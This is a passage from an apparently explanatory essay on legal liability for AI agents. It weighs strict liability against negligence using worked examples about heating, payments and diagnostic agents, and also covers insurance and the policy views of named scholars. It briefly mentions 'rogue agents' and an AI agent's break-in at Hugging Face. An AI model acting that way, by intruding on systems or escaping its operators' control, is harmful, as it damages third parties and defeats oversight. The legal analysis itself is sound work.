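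Strict liability could discourage some kinds of record-keeping. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model for anyone to download or keep it on its own servers, where it can log what users do. If someone uses the downloaded version in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model was involved. Both rules give the developer this incentive to choose the riskier release, but under negligence it must also consider that a court may find the choice careless. Similarly, a deployer could make its agent harder to trace by running it through accounts that don't carry the firm's name.

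A victim can't sue without knowing whose agent did the damage. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Strict liability would therefore work better with a separate duty to log what agents do and make them identifiable.

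### Objections to strict liability

Some members of IMDA's group worried about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the consequences. If only developers were liable, the management firm could leave its heating agent unsupervised and the developer would pay for any harm. This concern is weaker if the firm itself is strictly liable, since it chooses the agent's settings. If a user's own carelessness contributes to her loss, a court can reduce her compensation, as Herbosch recommends. The bookseller had no say in how the firm used its agent, so compensating her in full would not make her careless about it.

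The group also heard the objection that strict liability treats a firm that invested in testing and guardrails the same as one that didn't. That is true once an accident has happened, but the careful firm should have fewer accidents. In the example with the task worth 6, the precaution cuts the deployer's expected bill from 12 to 7. Other members thought careful firms should pay anyway, because they knowingly deploy agents that can be unpredictable. But strict liability loses the public information that a finding of fault provides about which firms behaved badly.

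Strict liability also works poorly when a company can't pay for the harm it might cause. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can lose no more than its assets, so it ignores most of the harm. The table shows what his figures imply, in millions of dollars.

| Safety measures | Their cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus the developer's expected loss | Cost plus society's expected loss |
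|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

In Ramakrishnan's example, comprehensive measures would be best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses basic ones. He argues that negligence gives the developer a reason to do more, because it escapes liability if it takes enough care. If courts required advanced measures, the developer would adopt them, since they cost 50 and it would otherwise face a total of 60. If courts required comprehensive measures, which cost 200, it would stay with basic ones and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore helps in this example only when the required precautions cost less than the developer stands to lose.

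The same problem affects a small letting agency whose agent could flood a whole street. Compulsory insurance would help, because the agency would have to pay for the risk before any accident. For developers, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of something much worse. If there are 1,000 such warnings for every catastrophe, damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but only ten times that loss if there are ten warnings. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen.

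Another objection is that strict liability could delay the adoption of agents that are safer than people. The payments agent causes losses of 20,000 euros a year, compared with the clerk's 50,000. If the firm already pays for the clerk's careless mistakes, it may still be better off switching to the agent under strict liability. The objection is stronger where no one is liable for mistakes that people make despite taking care. Suppose careful radiologists miss 30 tumours a year and an AI system would miss 10. A hospital that is strictly liable for the system's errors would pay for those 10 if it used the system, but for none of the radiologists' 30 if it didn't. To impose strict liability without discouraging hospitals from using the system, a legislature would need to subsidise it or compensate patients whether the system or a radiologist missed the tumour.

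Contracts can also push losses onto weaker parties. IMDA's group expected this to continue under any liability rule, because large companies can write terms that make their customers responsible. A letting agency might have to compensate the bookseller for a flaw in a model it couldn't inspect, and the developer's terms might then prevent it from recovering the money. The group considered letting victims claim from any of a defined set of companies, which would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. One company could pay first, so that the victim didn't have to wait for a technical dispute to end. This would protect the agency only if the law also stopped the developer from excluding its share by contract.

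The group also discussed narrower forms of strict liability. A law could limit it to high-risk uses, cap the amount payable, cover only losses close to the agent's act, or apply only between businesses and consumers. The last option would leave out the bookseller, who is neither a consumer nor the firm's customer. Covering only close losses would suit her better because it could still include her ruined stock, though not the lost trade of a café in the closed street.

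### How insurers treat agents

Insurance can turn an uncertain future loss into a yearly premium that a deployer has to consider when it decides how to use an agent. If an insurer charges more when a firm removes human approval, the firm pays for the added autonomy right away. But the insurer has to know how the firm has set up the agent, and it needs enough claims to estimate the risk. When models change often, old claims are a poor guide to future losses.

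Some insurers have responded by excluding the risk. Late in 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. One clause applies to injury and property damage, so a deployer whose policy includes it might have no cover for a flood caused by its heating agent.

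A major concern is that thousands of businesses may rely on the same model and suffer losses together. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses caused at once by an agent's mistake.

Other insurers sell specialised cover. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers policies that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. Both require the deployer or its supplier to show how well the system works, as it would have to under presumed fault.

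Narrow uses of AI should be easier to insure than general-purpose models. A firm that uses an agent to heat 12 buildings can tell its insurer the age of the pipes and the value of the shops next door. Ramakrishnan argues that developers of general-purpose models would struggle to insure against every way people might misuse them. California's highest court raised a similar concern in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), when it refused to make manufacturers of sound parts liable for other companies' dangerous products. Because deployers should be able to insure more easily, there is reason to make them pay before developers for ordinary accidents.

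### What researchers have measured

The predictions about how deployers would respond to each rule rest mainly on theory. The experiments with human reviewers measured how many dangerous actions the reviewers stopped, but did not measure how businesses change their oversight when the law changes. The concerns in IMDA's group about moral hazard and discouraged investment were opinions.

Evidence from other industries supports parts of both arguments. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that American workplace death rates would have been more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation, which pays injured workers without requiring them to prove fault. Many employers' premiums depend partly on their accident records. This suggests that requiring businesses to pay for injuries regardless of fault can make them safer when their insurance prices reflect how safe they are.

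Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies suggesting that litigation deters companies more through harm to their reputation than through the damages they pay. A study of car recalls also found that private lawsuits helped uncover defects. Both findings favour rules that give claimants a reason to investigate what a company did. However, he also cites research on vaccines, where the American market recovered and new products appeared after Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits. That supports the concern about outside benefits, but vaccines protect people who never receive them, and few office agents offer a comparable benefit to people who don't use them.

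### Who favours which rule

Weil favours strict liability for developers of the most advanced AI systems. He argues that these developers understand the risks better than regulators, and that following the industry's best practices may not make the systems safe. In October 2026, Weil still thought current law was inadequate for rogue agents. Porcaro reaches a similar conclusion because some of the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure "cannot be fully mitigated".

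Both rely on the rule that people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. This rule would rarely apply to deployers, because under the Restatement (Third) an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous, and using an office agent is increasingly common. Strict liability for ordinary deployers would probably need a statute.

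Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, mainly because it can take outside benefits into account and, he thinks, gives better incentives to companies that could go bankrupt. He also thinks lawsuits alone are not enough, and wants government or independent experts to make sure developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

Herbosch concludes that strict liability is too inflexible for deployers, and that their duty of care should instead rise as they learn more about an agent and its limits. Elsewhere, though, he calls strict liability necessary for both developers and deployers when victims had no choice about the use of AI. He also thinks a deployer's liability could come close to strict liability in simple cases where it has all the relevant information. A duty that rises with knowledge could lead deployers to avoid learning about their agents, so courts would have to treat them as knowing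 what they could easily have found out.

IMDA's group did not agree on a rule. Supporters of strict liability wanted to spare victims disputes about who in a long supply chain was at fault. They expected companies to respond by limiting their products' uses and adding safeguards. Opponents feared open-ended liability, because an agent's mistakes can spread widely and unpredictably. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks AI companies and users to consider whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

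The article *Just Strict Liability* defends payment without fault on moral grounds. It argues that people owe one another a kind of attention that machines can't give. Someone who hands a task to a machine therefore withholds that attention, even when delegating is reasonable, and should pay for the resulting harm. This argument applies to deployers however they respond to incentives. But under it the firm would have to pay for the payments agent's mistakes even though the agent does less harm than the clerk did, which is hard to justify to people who care mainly about reducing harm.

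In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey reject a single rule and would choose between negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation depending on the setting. For deployers, the case for strict liability is strongest when an agent does a narrow job many times, the remaining harm falls on strangers, and outsiders gain little from its work. The heating agent fits this description much better than the hospital's diagnostic system.
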